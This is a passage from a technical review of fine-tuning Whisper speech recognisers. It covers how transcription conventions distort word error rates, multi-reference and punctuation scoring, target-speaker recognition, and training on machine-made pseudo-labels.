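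They then transcribed 500 of the test recordings again, without looking at the original labels. Where several transcriptions were acceptable, they listed them all, as in "{10|ten} {mm|millimeters}". Where the speech was too unclear to list the possibilities, they used a wildcard that matches any words or none. The recordings were only two to five seconds long, but about half needed listed alternatives or a wildcard.

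Sedukhin and Kostin's scoring software searches the listed alternatives for the combination that gives the fewest errors, and it counts no errors for words that fall on a wildcard. It counts any run of more than four inserted words as four, because Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a word, and one such recording can distort the average.

They scored each checkpoint on the new labels, the original labels, and the original labels after lighter and heavier normalisation. The heavier normalisation removed filler words, standardised numbers and converted English borrowings into Russian. By step 800, whisper-medium had gained about 3% WER on the original labels with either normaliser, and 0% on the new labels.

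Sedukhin and Kostin attribute this to the original labels consistently penalising acceptable alternatives. Random mistakes in a test set raise every model's WER by a similar amount and shouldn't change which checkpoint looks best. But if the labels always use one of two acceptable spellings, a model can avoid the penalty by learning that spelling. Their example is a common Russian swear word that the corpus and the original Whisper spelled differently. A general-purpose normaliser is unlikely to have a rule that treats the two spellings as the same.

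This is good evidence that most of whisper-medium's apparent gain at step 800 came from the corpus's conventions, though the model may have learned other things too. The wildcards cover the least clear speech, so the new labels wouldn't show any improvement there. They also accept some common misspellings, which would hide an improvement in spelling. And with only 500 short recordings, a small real gain could be hard to distinguish from random variation.

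The experiment also can't show how much of the gain on other datasets is illusory. That depends on how often a corpus departs from the base model's conventions and how much the model still has to learn. Zolkepli's recognisers, for example, clearly improved when they learned to write languages in the correct script. The risk of an illusory gain is greatest when a model is already good. Sedukhin and Kostin estimate that even in clear speech, 1–2% of words have more than one acceptable form. If a model's WER is 3%, those words could account for half of its errors.

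### Scottish phone calls

A convention can also make a fine-tuned model look worse than it is. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Whisper large-v3 models on calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in the south-east. They used 47 hours of calls for one model and 46 for the other, and also tested both on a public dataset of people with British and Irish accents reading sentences aloud.

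| WER | Read sentences | Charity calls | Housing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 3.64% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Tuned on charity calls | 3.98% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Tuned on housing calls | 3.97% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

Fine-tuning seemed to make the models slightly worse on the read sentences. But many of the errors Torgbi and colleagues sampled were differences of style. The tuned models wrote "10.30" for "half past 10" and "whiskey" for "whisky". When a reader stumbled, they wrote "trough sorry trough", where the reference had only "trough". After Torgbi and colleagues automatically corrected for spacing, date formats and American spellings, the gap between the tuned models and the original closed.

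Some of the errors introduced by fine-tuning were real mistakes. One tuned model wrote "neutrally assured destruction" for "mutually assured destruction", and another turned the name Courtney into "court name". Fine-tuning also corrected some real mistakes, such as the original Whisper's transcription of the place name Cambuslang as "canvas lying". An average WER combines these mistakes and corrections with the changes of style.

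The large gains on the phone calls are harder to interpret. Torgbi and colleagues found that the tuned models recognised some words the original had got wrong, such as "female", which it had written as "email", and that many of the remaining errors were only differences such as "all right" and "alright". But unlike Sedukhin and Kostin, they didn't re-transcribe the calls with alternatives, so we don't know how much of the 9.6-point gain on the charity calls came from learning the transcribers' habits.

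### Two correct transcripts of one recording

People who transcribe conversation must choose whether to write down every "um", repetition and false start (a verbatim transcript) or leave them out (a non-verbatim one). For *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the transcription company Rev obtained both kinds of transcript for 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls.

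They first tried to remove the difference with rules. On the podcasts, OpenAI's transcription service had a WER of 11.21% against the verbatim transcripts. Removing filler words, applying Whisper's normaliser, and deleting stutters, repetitions and phrases like "you know" brought the WER down to 9.23%. When they accepted either human version at each point where the two differed, the WER fell to 5.45%.

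Rev's own service can produce either style, which makes for a useful comparison.

| WER on podcasts | Verbatim reference | Non-verbatim reference | Either accepted | Only where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev, verbatim | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Rev, non-verbatim | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |
| OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |

With a single reference, the Rev setting that matches its style has a word error rate (WER) four or five points lower, but the settings are almost equal when matching either reference counts. On the earnings calls, Rev had the lowest WER on each single reference (7.74% and 5.37%), but OpenAI had the lowest when either version counted, with 4.50% compared with Rev's 5.29% and 6.35%. Rev's transcribers wrote the references, so its models probably had an advantage in matching their style.

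If WER is computed exactly, accepting more reference transcripts can lower it but never raise it, so a lower WER isn't in itself evidence of a better test. If one transcriber makes a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake isn't penalised. McNamara and colleagues suggest that with three or more transcripts, a vote could correct such mistakes.

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, try to separate content from style by measuring content loss, the share of words in the clean, non-verbatim transcript that are missing from the model's output. On TED-LIUM, a set of recorded talks, Whisper's WER is 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the style of the reference, while its content loss is 3.8% either way. On AMI, a set of recorded meetings, they attribute about 60% of Whisper's reported WER to style. This may be too high, because they count every error except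 missing words as style, which would include words that Whisper made up.

### Matching a benchmark's conventions

Some released models seem to have learned several benchmarks' conventions and to switch between them. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open recognisers on words that can be written in two ways. LibriSpeech spells out "Mister", while VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, uses "Mr", so a model that always writes one form will match only one of the datasets. Six of the 11 models switched to match the dataset significantly more often than random alternation would. Eight did so for pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", which both occur within LibriSpeech.

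The models also reproduced mistakes in VoxPopuli's transcripts, which often omit words that the speaker clearly said, such as an opening "thank you, Mr President". Lebryk and colleagues found likely errors by looking for places where four other accurate models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. Human corrections, where available, confirmed 93% of these errors. The six models with the best VoxPopuli scores, between 5.4% and 5.8% WER, reproduced 18–30% of the errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

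Many of the models left out words less often when a generic synthetic voice read the same text. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a real recording also greatly reduced the omissions in five models. These models can evidently transcribe the omitted words, but something in the sound of the benchmark recordings makes them leave the words out.

Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the models acquired this behaviour. Having some of the same speakers in the training and test sets doesn't explain it, since the models reproduced no more errors for those speakers than for others. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set is one plausible cause, but choosing between models by their benchmark scores could have a similar effect.

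### Measures that would show the change

The most direct measure of lost punctuation is the punctuation error rate, or PER, which Meister and colleagues introduced along with their punctuated version of LibriSpeech. It aligns the two texts with every punctuation mark replaced by the same placeholder, then checks whether the marks in matching positions are the same:

$$\mathrm{PER} = \frac{S_P + D_P + I_P}{S_P + D_P + I_P + C_P}$$

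Here $S_P$, $D_P$ and $I_P$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted marks, and $C_P$ is the number of correct ones. If a model writes "Let's eat Bob!" for "Let's eat, Bob!", it gets one mark right and omits the other, so its PER is 50%, while its raw WER is 20%. The adapted model in the plumber example would have a PER of 100%.

A low PER is hard to achieve even for a model that punctuates well. Whisper-base, one of the smaller Whisper models, scored 37% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, and Meister and colleagues' best model scored 29%. In one breakdown by type of mark, the rate was 33% for commas but 16% for question marks. Many commas are optional, so some of the comma errors are probably differences of convention too. PER is therefore most useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, where a rise from 37% to nearly 100% would be unmistakable.

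PER ignores capitals, which need a separate score. Raw WER counts both capitals and punctuation, but this only helps if the reference has them. Raw WER can also be sensitive to details of the text processing. When Meister and colleagues tuned a separate punctuation model that worked on a recogniser's output, raw WER fell from 26.4% to 9.5%, while PER fell only from 38.4% to 36.6%. Better punctuation can hardly explain such a large drop in raw WER when PER fell so little. The scoring may have handled the spaces around punctuation marks differently for the tuned and untuned versions.

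The best test for spellings, numerals and fillers uses references that include the acceptable alternatives. McNamara and colleagues expect two full transcripts to cost about twice as much as one. Listing alternatives within a single transcript may be cheaper, and Sedukhin and Kostin argue that it often makes annotation easier, because the annotator doesn't have to choose between equally good options. *Vimarsha* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, takes a similar approach to variant spellings and to English words mixed into other languages. The ranking of the ten models tested on it changed substantially depending on how flexible the references were.

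These references usually leave out case and punctuation, so a researcher who wants to know what fine-tuning has changed needs at least two scores, one for the words and one for the formatting. A simpler way to check whether a model has stopped punctuating, without references, is to run the base and adapted models on the same recordings and count how many of each model's transcripts contain a capital letter or a full stop.

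## A Whisper experiment with human labels and with the model's own labels

Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Whisper with prompt tuning to target-speaker ASR*, adapted Whisper to transcribe one chosen person from a recording of two people talking at once. The adapted model learned to transcribe the right person but stopped writing capitals and punctuation. When they trained it on the original Whisper's transcripts instead of human ones, it wrote capitals and punctuation again.

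### One voice out of two

In target-speaker recognition, a system uses information about one speaker to transcribe only that person's words from a recording of overlapping speech. The original Whisper can't take this information as input, so it often transcribes the wrong person or both. Ma and colleagues tested it on Libri2Mix, a dataset made by overlaying pairs of LibriSpeech recordings. Both recordings start together, so the longer one overlaps all of the shorter one. On the mixtures without background noise, Whisper-large had a word error rate (WER) of 78.92%. Many of the errors are probably correctly transcribed words from the other speaker.

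To specify which speaker Whisper should transcribe, the researchers used a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a sample of someone's voice. They froze Whisper's weights and trained only a soft prompt and a projection, which converts the speaker embedding into a form Whisper can use. They trained these on 58 hours of mixtures. "Deep" prompts, which act at every layer, like prefix tuning, worked best. With 1.97 million trainable parameters, about 0.1% of the size of Whisper-large, these prompts reduced its WER to 14.82%.

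Ma and colleagues also tried LoRA and full fine-tuning. They concluded that prompt tuning performs comparably to the best fully trained systems with about 1% as many parameters for each new task. However, "comparably" allows for a gap of a few points, since later papers quote 11.98% as the study's result on clean mixtures, which means another configuration did almost three points better than the deep prompts with 1.97 million parameters.

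Some of that gap could be chance. In *Asymmetric Classifier-Free Guidance for Target-Speaker ASR*, Guan and Whitehill (2026) trained a target-speaker version of the much smaller Whisper-small four times, changing only the random seed. Its WER on clean Libri2Mix averaged 17.59%, with a standard deviation of 1.96 points, and the best run reached 15.66%. They quote 19.06% for Ma and colleagues' LoRA version of the same model, which is well within the range different seeds could produce.

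### The lost punctuation

Ma and colleagues attribute the change in style to LibriSpeech's transcripts, which they used as training labels. The WER of 14.82% does not reflect the change, because they normalised the text before scoring it. Their printed example of the new style is in lower case, but LibriSpeech's transcripts are in capitals, so they presumably lower-cased either the labels or the example.

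It may be easier for a prompt to bring out a style that a model can already write than to create a new one. This could explain why such a small prompt changed Whisper's style so thoroughly, while Lester and colleagues' soft prompts had difficulty removing T5's opening marker. Whisper's training set probably included some unpunctuated captions that the filters missed, whereas all of T5's earlier training targets included the marker.

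People can also use prompts to change conventions deliberately. In *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026), a text prompt containing speaker labels led Whisper to insert similar labels into Dutch transcripts. Prompt tuning made it do this consistently through long recordings and also improved its verbatim transcription.

### Labels from the clean recordings

Ma and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that each mixture began as two separate recordings. The procedure has four steps:

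1. Take a LibriSpeech recording before mixing, when only one person is talking.
2. Transcribe it with the original Whisper, which adds its usual capitals and punctuation.
3. Mix in the second person's recording.
4. Train the soft prompt and the projection to produce the transcript from step 2, given the mixture and the first person's speaker embedding.

They call these transcripts auto-labels. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two recordings and $e_A$ is the first person's speaker embedding, the auto-label and the training loss are

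$$\hat{y}_A = \text{Whisper}(x_A), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log P_{\phi}(\hat{y}_A \mid x_A + x_B,\; e_A)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the prompt and the projection. This is the same cross-entropy loss as before with a different label.

In the paper's example, "dear me why did you do that" becomes "Dear me, why did you do that?". A label with the capital that the base model predicts adds almost nothing to the loss, as in the earlier calculation for "dear", and the same is true of every other capital and comma that Whisper would have written anyway. Most of the remaining loss comes from following the wrong speaker, which is the error that training the prompt should fix.

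### Why the labeller needs an easier recording

If the original Whisper had transcribed the mixtures, the labels would have been useless, since its WER on them was nearly 79%. But Whisper is very accurate on single speakers. *DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2025) reports a WER of 2.5% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings for a later version, Whisper-large-v3-turbo. Labels of this quality are nearly as good as the human transcripts.

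The separate recordings also supply information that Whisper could not have got from the mixtures. When a model trains on its own label for the same recording, it already gives that transcript a high probability, so training mostly makes it more confident in what it would have written anyway. In Ma and colleagues' method, Whisper labels a recording of one person, and the adapted model trains on a mixture of two people. The label keeps Whisper's writing style and also shows the adapted model which words belong to the chosen speaker.

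Researchers had already used clean recordings to supervise training on mixed ones. *Cocktail HuBERT* (2023) describes a speech model that learns from recordings without transcripts. Its training targets are sequences of units, which are codes for short stretches of sound. The method takes the units of each separate recording, mixes the recordings with varying lengths, volumes and delays, and trains the model to predict every speaker's units from the mixture. The units carry no spelling or punctuation, so the benefit comes entirely from computing them from cleaner recordings.

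For real conversations, a microphone close to each speaker can provide the easier recording. *Semi-supervised multi-channel speaker diarization with cross-channel attention* (2023) uses this idea for diarization, which means working out who speaks when. A speech detector uses the audio from each person's own microphone to find when that person talks, and these times become labels for training a diarizer on audio from distant microphones. Ma and colleagues' method needs separate recordings or close microphones, so it can't be used in this form on most recordings of conversations on the internet.

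### One printed example

The evidence that auto-labels preserve Whisper's style is thin. Ma and colleagues print one example and give no punctuation error rate, count of capitals or other measure of formatting. They say the auto-labels caused "virtually no performance loss", but they don't give the WER. Even a published difference of half a point would have been hard to interpret without repeated runs, given how much Guan and Whitehill's results varied between seeds.

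The basic claim is still believable because the training labels changed from unpunctuated to punctuated text, and the loss directly trains the model to copy whichever style the labels use. The example doesn't show how well the adapted model punctuates. It may write full stops reliably but put commas in the wrong places, particularly where the second speaker hides a pause or a change in intonation. The auto-labels also contain Whisper's own punctuation mistakes.

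A stronger test would take fairly little work, because Meister and colleagues' LibriSpeech-PC could supply punctuated references for most of the sentences in Libri2Mix. A researcher could then compare the punctuation error rates of the original Whisper on clean recordings, Whisper with a prompt trained on human labels, and Whisper with a prompt trained on auto-labels. The error rate on clean recordings would show how much of the error is due to Whisper's normal punctuation and how much to the overlapping speech.

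A user who no longer needs the new task can restore Whisper's punctuation without auto-labels by leaving out the soft prompt, which brings back the original model. The punctuation's return also shows that Whisper hadn't lost its ability to punctuate. But without the prompt, Whisper can't follow a chosen speaker, so a user who wants a punctuated transcript of one voice among several needs an adapted model that also punctuates.

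### Timestamps that nobody trained

Ma and colleagues found that the adapted Whisper could still produce timestamps, even though the training data had none. They present this and the return of punctuation as evidence that the adapted model keeps Whisper's original features, but they report no comparison that would show whether the auto-labels affected the timestamps.

The model may also have kept its timestamps because a small prompt on a frozen model changes too little to disturb them, or because the training never discouraged them. Whisper's decoder starts from a few control tokens, one of which turns timestamps off. If this token was present throughout the training, the training would have done little to change the model's behaviour when the token is absent. One test would be to train a prompt on the human labels and then request timestamps from the adapted model. If they appeared, the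 auto-labels would not be necessary for keeping them.

In another study, Whisper stopped predicting timestamps after Timmel and colleagues fine-tuned it on single sentences of Swiss German. That study used both a different kind of training and a different dataset, so we can't tell which explains the different result.

### Later target-speaker systems

Later researchers greatly reduced the error rate but paid less attention to style. In *Empowering Whisper as a Joint Multi-Talker and Target-Talker Speech Recognition System*, Meng, Kang and colleagues (2024) kept Whisper frozen and inserted a small network between the second and third layers of its encoder. This network splits the mixed sound into one stream for each speaker. Another component compares the streams with three seconds of the target speaker's voice and picks the one that matches. A soft prompt of four vectors adapts the decoder.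 With Whisper-large and the same limited training data as Ma and colleagues, the WER was 10.79%, and with more training data it fell to 7.97%.

Meng and colleagues also scored normalised text, but they did test whether Whisper kept its other languages. After training only on English mixtures, the system had a character error rate of 28.94% on mixtures of two Mandarin speakers. One more round of training, on Mandarin, reduced this to 17.81%. They conclude that the method largely maintains Whisper's multilingual abilities. The system still transcribes Mandarin, but a comparison on single Mandarin speakers before and after training would have shown how much accuracy it had lost.

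*SQ-Whisper* (Guo et al., 2024) uses a module that queries a sample of the target speaker's voice and turns the result into prompts for Whisper. With LoRA and changes to the speed of the training recordings, SQ-Whisper had a WER of 22.0% on recordings of real meetings, compared with 51.1% for the original Whisper.

Another group of systems uses diarization instead of a voice sample. In *Target Speaker ASR with Whisper*, Polok, Klement and colleagues (2024) labelled each short stretch of a recording as silence, the target speaking alone, other people speaking, or an overlap between them. Whisper's encoder then transforms its representation of the sound differently for each label. They briefly trained only the new parts, then the whole model, so removing the new parts does not restore the original Whisper. On Libri2Mix with background noise, the WER was 10.9% when the system received the true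 times at which each person spoke, and 14.9% when a diarizer estimated them. Ma and colleagues' figure was 26.4%, but their system had only a voice sample.

The 2025 DiCoW paper, which develops this method further, handles capitals in an unusual way. For each label, Polok and colleagues computed the loss once in lower case and once in upper case, and trained on whichever was smaller. Suppose the label is "DEAR ME" and the model is much more likely to output "Dear me". The lower-case version will probably have the smaller loss, since it differs from the model's version only in the first letter. Training therefore doesn't push the model to write entirely in capitals, but it does push it to write "dear" instead of "Dear". The method does nothing for punctuation, which is the same in both versions of the label.

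Writing in capitals may also cause a model to misspell words. Guan and Whitehill print an example in which their model writes "stoo" for "stew" and "carrets" for "carrots". The word fragments that the model was choosing between, such as "STE" and "CAR", are in capitals. This suggests that the model had learned to write in LibriSpeech's style, though Guan and Whitehill don't discuss it. Whisper's vocabulary has single tokens for many common words in lower case, but it usually has to build the same words in capitals from several fragments, and each extra fragment is another chance to make a spelling mistake. Nobody has tested whether this explains the errors, though training the same model on lower-case labels would be a simple test.

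Training on mixtures might have damaged Whisper's normal performance on single speakers. Compared with the original Whisper, DiCoW's single-speaker WER fell from 2.5% to 2.1% on clean LibriSpeech recordings but rose from 4.3% to 5.3% on TED-LIUM's talks. Polok and colleagues point out that LibriSpeech was in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that corpus's conventions. They also tested DiCoW with an extra component that helps to choose the output tokens, which they first trained on LibriSpeech alone. Adding this component lowered the WER on LibriSpeech to 1.9% but raised it to 8.5% on TED-LIUM.

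### A timestamp convention that caused errors

The DiCoW team later found that the model had learned an unhelpful timestamp convention from their labels. Sometimes one of Whisper's 30-second windows ends while someone is still talking. Whisper's original training transcripts omitted the end timestamp for the unfinished utterance, but DiCoW's training labels always included one. *SE-DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2026) removed these extra timestamps to match Whisper's convention.

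With true speaker timings, this lowered the error rate from 19.6% to 17.6% on NOTSOFAR-1, a set of recorded meetings, and from 17.5% to 16.0% on distant-microphone recordings of AMI meetings. More training data can't explain the improvement, because the older model had been trained on a larger version of NOTSOFAR-1. A likely reason is that Whisper uses its last timestamp to set where the next window starts. If it marks an unfinished utterance as finished, the next window may begin in the middle of a sentence.

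In this case, human-written words in Whisper's own timestamp format worked better than the same words in a different format. Preserving a base model's conventions can therefore improve accuracy as well as style, at least when the surrounding software depends on those conventions.

Kocour, Karafiat and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Diarization-Conditioned Whisper for End-to-End Multi-Talker Speech Recognition*, deliberately changed the timestamp format. Their system, SA-DiCoW, transcribes all speakers in one sequence, with timestamps that also identify the speaker. To make the model learn the new format more reliably, they gave these timestamps five times as much weight in the loss as other tokens. The extra weight reduced the error rate on clean Libri2Mix from 3.9% to 3.4%. The version of DiCoW that they tested had an error rate of 4.8%.

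The table shows how error rates on Libri2Mix have fallen. Small differences between rows mean little, because the systems differ in their training data and the later ones are scored with versions of WER designed for several speakers.

| System | Information about the target | Clean mixtures | Mixtures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Voice sample | 12.0% | 26.4% |
| Meng and colleagues | Voice sample | 8.0% | – |
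| SQ-Whisper | Voice sample | – | 14.6% |
| DiCoW | Estimated timings | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| DiCoW | True timings | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| SA-DiCoW | True timings | 3.4% | – |
| SE-DiCoW | Estimated timings | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| SE-DiCoW | True timings | 2.8% | 7.7% |

### Training DiCoW on its own labels

In *Pandemonium*, the same team (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2026) again trained a target-speaker system on machine-made labels, this time because transcribed recordings of real conversations between several people are scarce. They had DiCoW transcribe 5,400 hours of conversation from YODAS2, a collection of YouTube audio in many languages. They had no separate recording of each speaker, so DiCoW had to label the same overlapping speech that the new model would be trained on. To remove some of the resulting mistakes, they filtered out transcripts in the wrong language, repeated phrases, and passages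 in which two speakers were transcribed as saying the same five words at once.

They then trained new DiCoW models on these labels and tested them on four sets of English recordings and two sets of Mandarin meetings. They measured errors with cpWER, which pairs the system's speakers with the real ones in whichever way gives the fewest errors. The English and Mandarin columns below are averages of their published results.

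| Training data | English | Mandarin | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiCoW data | 14.1% | 36.5% | 21.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 21.9% | 31.4% | 25.0% |
| DiCoW's labels, unfiltered | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% |
| DiCoW's labels, filtered | 15.5% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Filtered labels, then original data | 14.1% | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Filtered labels, then real meetings in both languages | 14.5% | 17.5% | 15.5% |

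The model trained on DiCoW's labels had a better overall average than DiCoW, but the whole advantage came from Mandarin. It was almost two points worse on English, which isn't surprising, because the original data included training recordings from two of the English test sets. The original data were also mostly English, while the YouTube recordings covered many languages. When Polok and colleagues continued training the model on the original data, English improved and Mandarin got five points worse. This looks like forgetting, which suggests that the self-labelled recordings helped the model keep or recover some of Whisper's Mandarin.

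The labels were less useful for Parakeet, a different recogniser that the team adapted in the same way. On the four English test sets, training on DiCoW's labels alone gave an error rate of 20.1%, compared with 15.0% for synthetic conversations alone. Training on synthetic conversations and then on DiCoW's labels gave 16.1%, which was also worse than synthetic conversations alone. Polok and colleagues suggest that the labels help with other languages, which the English tests don't measure. That could explain a lack of improvement in English, but not the higher error rates.

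Their best model, with an error rate of 13.1%, was trained on all three kinds of data, ending with real meetings. They didn't train a version on only synthetic conversations and real meetings, so we can't tell how much DiCoW's labels contributed to that result. They also didn't measure case or punctuation. DiCoW's labels would pass on whatever style DiCoW had after its own fine-tuning, which may differ from the original Whisper's style.

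## Training speech recognisers on machine-made transcripts

Ma and colleagues' auto-labels are a small example of pseudo-labelling, in which a recogniser (the student) trains on transcripts produced by a recogniser (the teacher). Sometimes the teacher is the same model before adaptation, so the transcripts already follow the student's conventions. More often the teacher is a different, larger model, and the student picks up the teacher's conventions, whatever conventions it followed before. In both cases, the student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes.

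### A model that teaches itself

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Recognizer*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on its own transcripts of difficult speech, such as noisy or accented recordings. On CHiME-4, a set of newspaper sentences read aloud in noisy places, the word error rate barely changed, going from 6.8% to 6.9%, as we would expect when a model trains on its own labels for the same recordings. Fine-tuning on human transcripts lowered it to 5.2%.

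To get more out of the same labels, they changed how much each token counts in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l} S_l \, \log P(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l}, x)$$

Here $\hat{y}_l$ is a token in Whisper's transcript of the recording $x$, and the weight $S_l$ estimates how likely that token is to be correct. The probability that Whisper gave the token is an unreliable estimate, because Whisper was highly confident in 60% of its wrong tokens and unconfident in 52% of its correct ones. Hu and colleagues therefore combined confidence with a measure of attention, which shows how much each token depends on the others. Correct tokens depended mostly on words in the transcript, while wrong ones depended mostly on a control token at the start. They also discarded the 20% of recordings whose transcripts changed most when they added random noise to Whisper's parameters. Together, these steps reduced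 the WER to 6.0%.

The remaining gap between 6.0% and 5.2% may exaggerate the value of human labels, because some of it could come from learning the corpus's conventions.

The self-taught model forgot little. On 11 other kinds of speech, it did better than the original Whisper on six and at most 0.2 points worse on four. Plain self-training made Whisper up to a point worse on seven. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model's own labels keep it from fitting too closely to unfamiliar data. Their main test of forgetting leaves out the model trained on human transcripts, so it doesn't show that human labels would have done more harm. The test also doesn't score formatting separately.

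### Google's comparison of human and machine labels

A different teacher can supply information the student lacks. Hwang, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, tested this on a Google recogniser for voice search. The student has 155 million parameters and transcribes speech as it arrives. The teacher has 600 million and can use much more of the sound that follows a word. They trained the student on the existing labels and on the teacher's labels for the same audio. They also tried a further training stage that directly minimises the expected number of word errors.

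| Training of the student | Voice search WER | Conversation WER |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Human labels, then error-minimising stage | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Pseudo-labels | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Pseudo-labels, then error-minimising stage | 5.5% | 2.6% |

Between the first and third models, users preferred the one trained on pseudo-labels by 30 to 8. That model beat the best model trained on human labels by only 0.4 points on voice search.

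The baseline's labels were "human" only in a loose sense. About 440,000 of the 575,000 hours were YouTube videos, with labels that Google had generated from the videos' transcriptions and filtered by confidence. People had transcribed the rest, including all 27,000 hours in the main voice-search set.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the result to the consistency of the teacher's transcripts. Google has a transcription policy, but its transcribers don't always follow it. A teacher trained on their transcripts learns the most common form and writes it nearly every time, so almost all of the student's labels use that form. Hwang and colleagues assume that a student trained on human labels wastes some of its capacity on the variation between transcribers.

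By the same reasoning, a student trained on human labels should also produce the most common form. It apparently did so less reliably, perhaps because a small model is worse at predicting which form is most common in a particular context.

The paper's evidence for this explanation is a list of six pairs of outputs. The model trained on human labels wrote "km per hour", "8 and 1/2" and "AC DC", while the other model wrote "km/h", "8 1/2" and "AC/DC". A fourth pair also concerns fractions, and a fifth, "under water" and "underwater", differs only by a space. Only the sixth, "a County" for "accounting", is clearly a misheard word.

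These examples fit the explanation, but they can't show how much of the 0.8-point gain came from formatting. If the test transcripts follow Google's policy, a model that follows it more closely will score better even if it recognises the same words, as in the Sova-RuDevices experiment. The users' preference shows the difference was noticeable, but formatting such as "km/h" may have influenced them too.

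The teacher was also a better recogniser, with a WER of about 4% on voice search, so its labels may have corrected some of the transcribers' mistakes. It had learned from human transcripts of the recordings it then relabelled, so its labels were closer to an edited version of those transcripts than to an independent replacement.

The transcripts may have made a difference. When the teacher labelled 900,000 hours of voice search for which it had never seen transcripts, the student's WER was 5.4%. With 150,000 hours of newer recordings, it was 5.5%. Both results are better than 5.9% but worse than the student's 5.1% on the transcribed recordings. Hwang and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in the audio, to which small models are sensitive, but their experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the transcripts.

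The conventions in the pseudo-labels ultimately came from people. The teacher was first trained on all the human labels, and Hwang and colleagues say that human labels are still needed to train a good first teacher. Pseudo-labelling made the transcripts follow an existing policy more consistently, but someone had to write that policy and most transcribers had to follow it.

### Distil-Whisper's filter

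*Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) used pseudo-labels to make Whisper smaller and faster. The main student model keeps the whole encoder of Whisper large-v2, frozen during training, but only the first and last of its 32 decoder layers. Because the student is a cut-down copy of its teacher, training largely restores behaviour the full model already had.

They trained it on about 21,000 hours of speech from nine public datasets, whose human transcripts follow different conventions. Restoring the punctuation where it was missing, as in LibriSpeech, would have kept the human words, but Gandhi and colleagues instead replaced every transcript with Whisper's own, which gave all nine datasets the same style. The student learned from these transcripts and also from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

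$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-label. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the student's. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to a comma and 0.4 to no comma, the KL term trains the student to treat both as acceptable.

Whisper sometimes repeats itself or writes sentences that nobody said. To keep such text out of the training data, Gandhi and colleagues compared each pseudo-label $\hat{y}$ with the human transcript $y$ and discarded the recording if

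$$\mathrm{WER}\big(\mathrm{norm}(y),\, \mathrm{norm}(\hat{y})\big) > \lambda$$

where norm is Whisper's English normaliser and $\lambda$ is a threshold. Suppose the human transcript is "DEAR ME WHY DID YOU DO THAT" and Whisper writes "Dear me, why did you do that?". After normalisation the two are identical, so the WER is zero and the student trains on Whisper's version, with its capitals and punctuation. If Whisper had added "Thanks for watching", the three extra words would give a WER of 3/7, or 43%, and a threshold of 10% would remove the recording. The human transcript decides whether a label stays in the training set, but none of its text reaches the student.

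The table shows the effect of different thresholds after a short training run. The WER is an average over 14 validation sets.

| Threshold | Data discarded | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 6% | 12.1% |
| 40% | 12% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 24% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 45% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 11.4% |

Gandhi and colleagues chose a threshold of 10%. Most of the benefit came from discarding the worst 6% of the data, where the pseudo-label had little in common with the human transcript. Tightening the threshold from there to 10% discarded another 39% of the data and gained 0.7 points.

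### What a strict filter discards

A strict filter mostly keeps recordings that Whisper already transcribes well. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a looser threshold might work better in a longer training run, when the amount of data matters more.

The filter is also stricter for short recordings. The average transcript from AMI, the set of recorded meetings, has about seven words, so a single difference gives a WER of 14% and the filter removes the recording. The average LibriSpeech transcript has about 33 words, so it can contain three differences and stay in. The filter will therefore tend to remove a larger share of conversation than of audiobooks, even if Whisper makes mistakes at the same rate in both.

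Some of those differences won't be mistakes. If a transcriber wrote down a repeated word and Whisper left it out, the normaliser doesn't remove the difference, so the filter counts it as an error. The human conventions can therefore influence which recordings the student is trained on, even though the human text isn't part of its training data. This may partly explain why the student did better than its teacher on held-out recordings from several of the training datasets. On SwitchBoard, a set of telephone conversations, its WER was 11.2%, compared with the teacher's 14.2%.

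On four datasets outside the training data, the fully trained student had an average WER of 10.1%, compared with 9.1% for Whisper large-v2, and ran 5.8 times faster. On long recordings the two were almost equally accurate, but they made different kinds of error.

| Long recordings | Whisper large-v2 | Distil-Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Inserted words | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Substituted words | 3.9% | 5.3% |
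| Omitted words | 4.5% | 4.2% |
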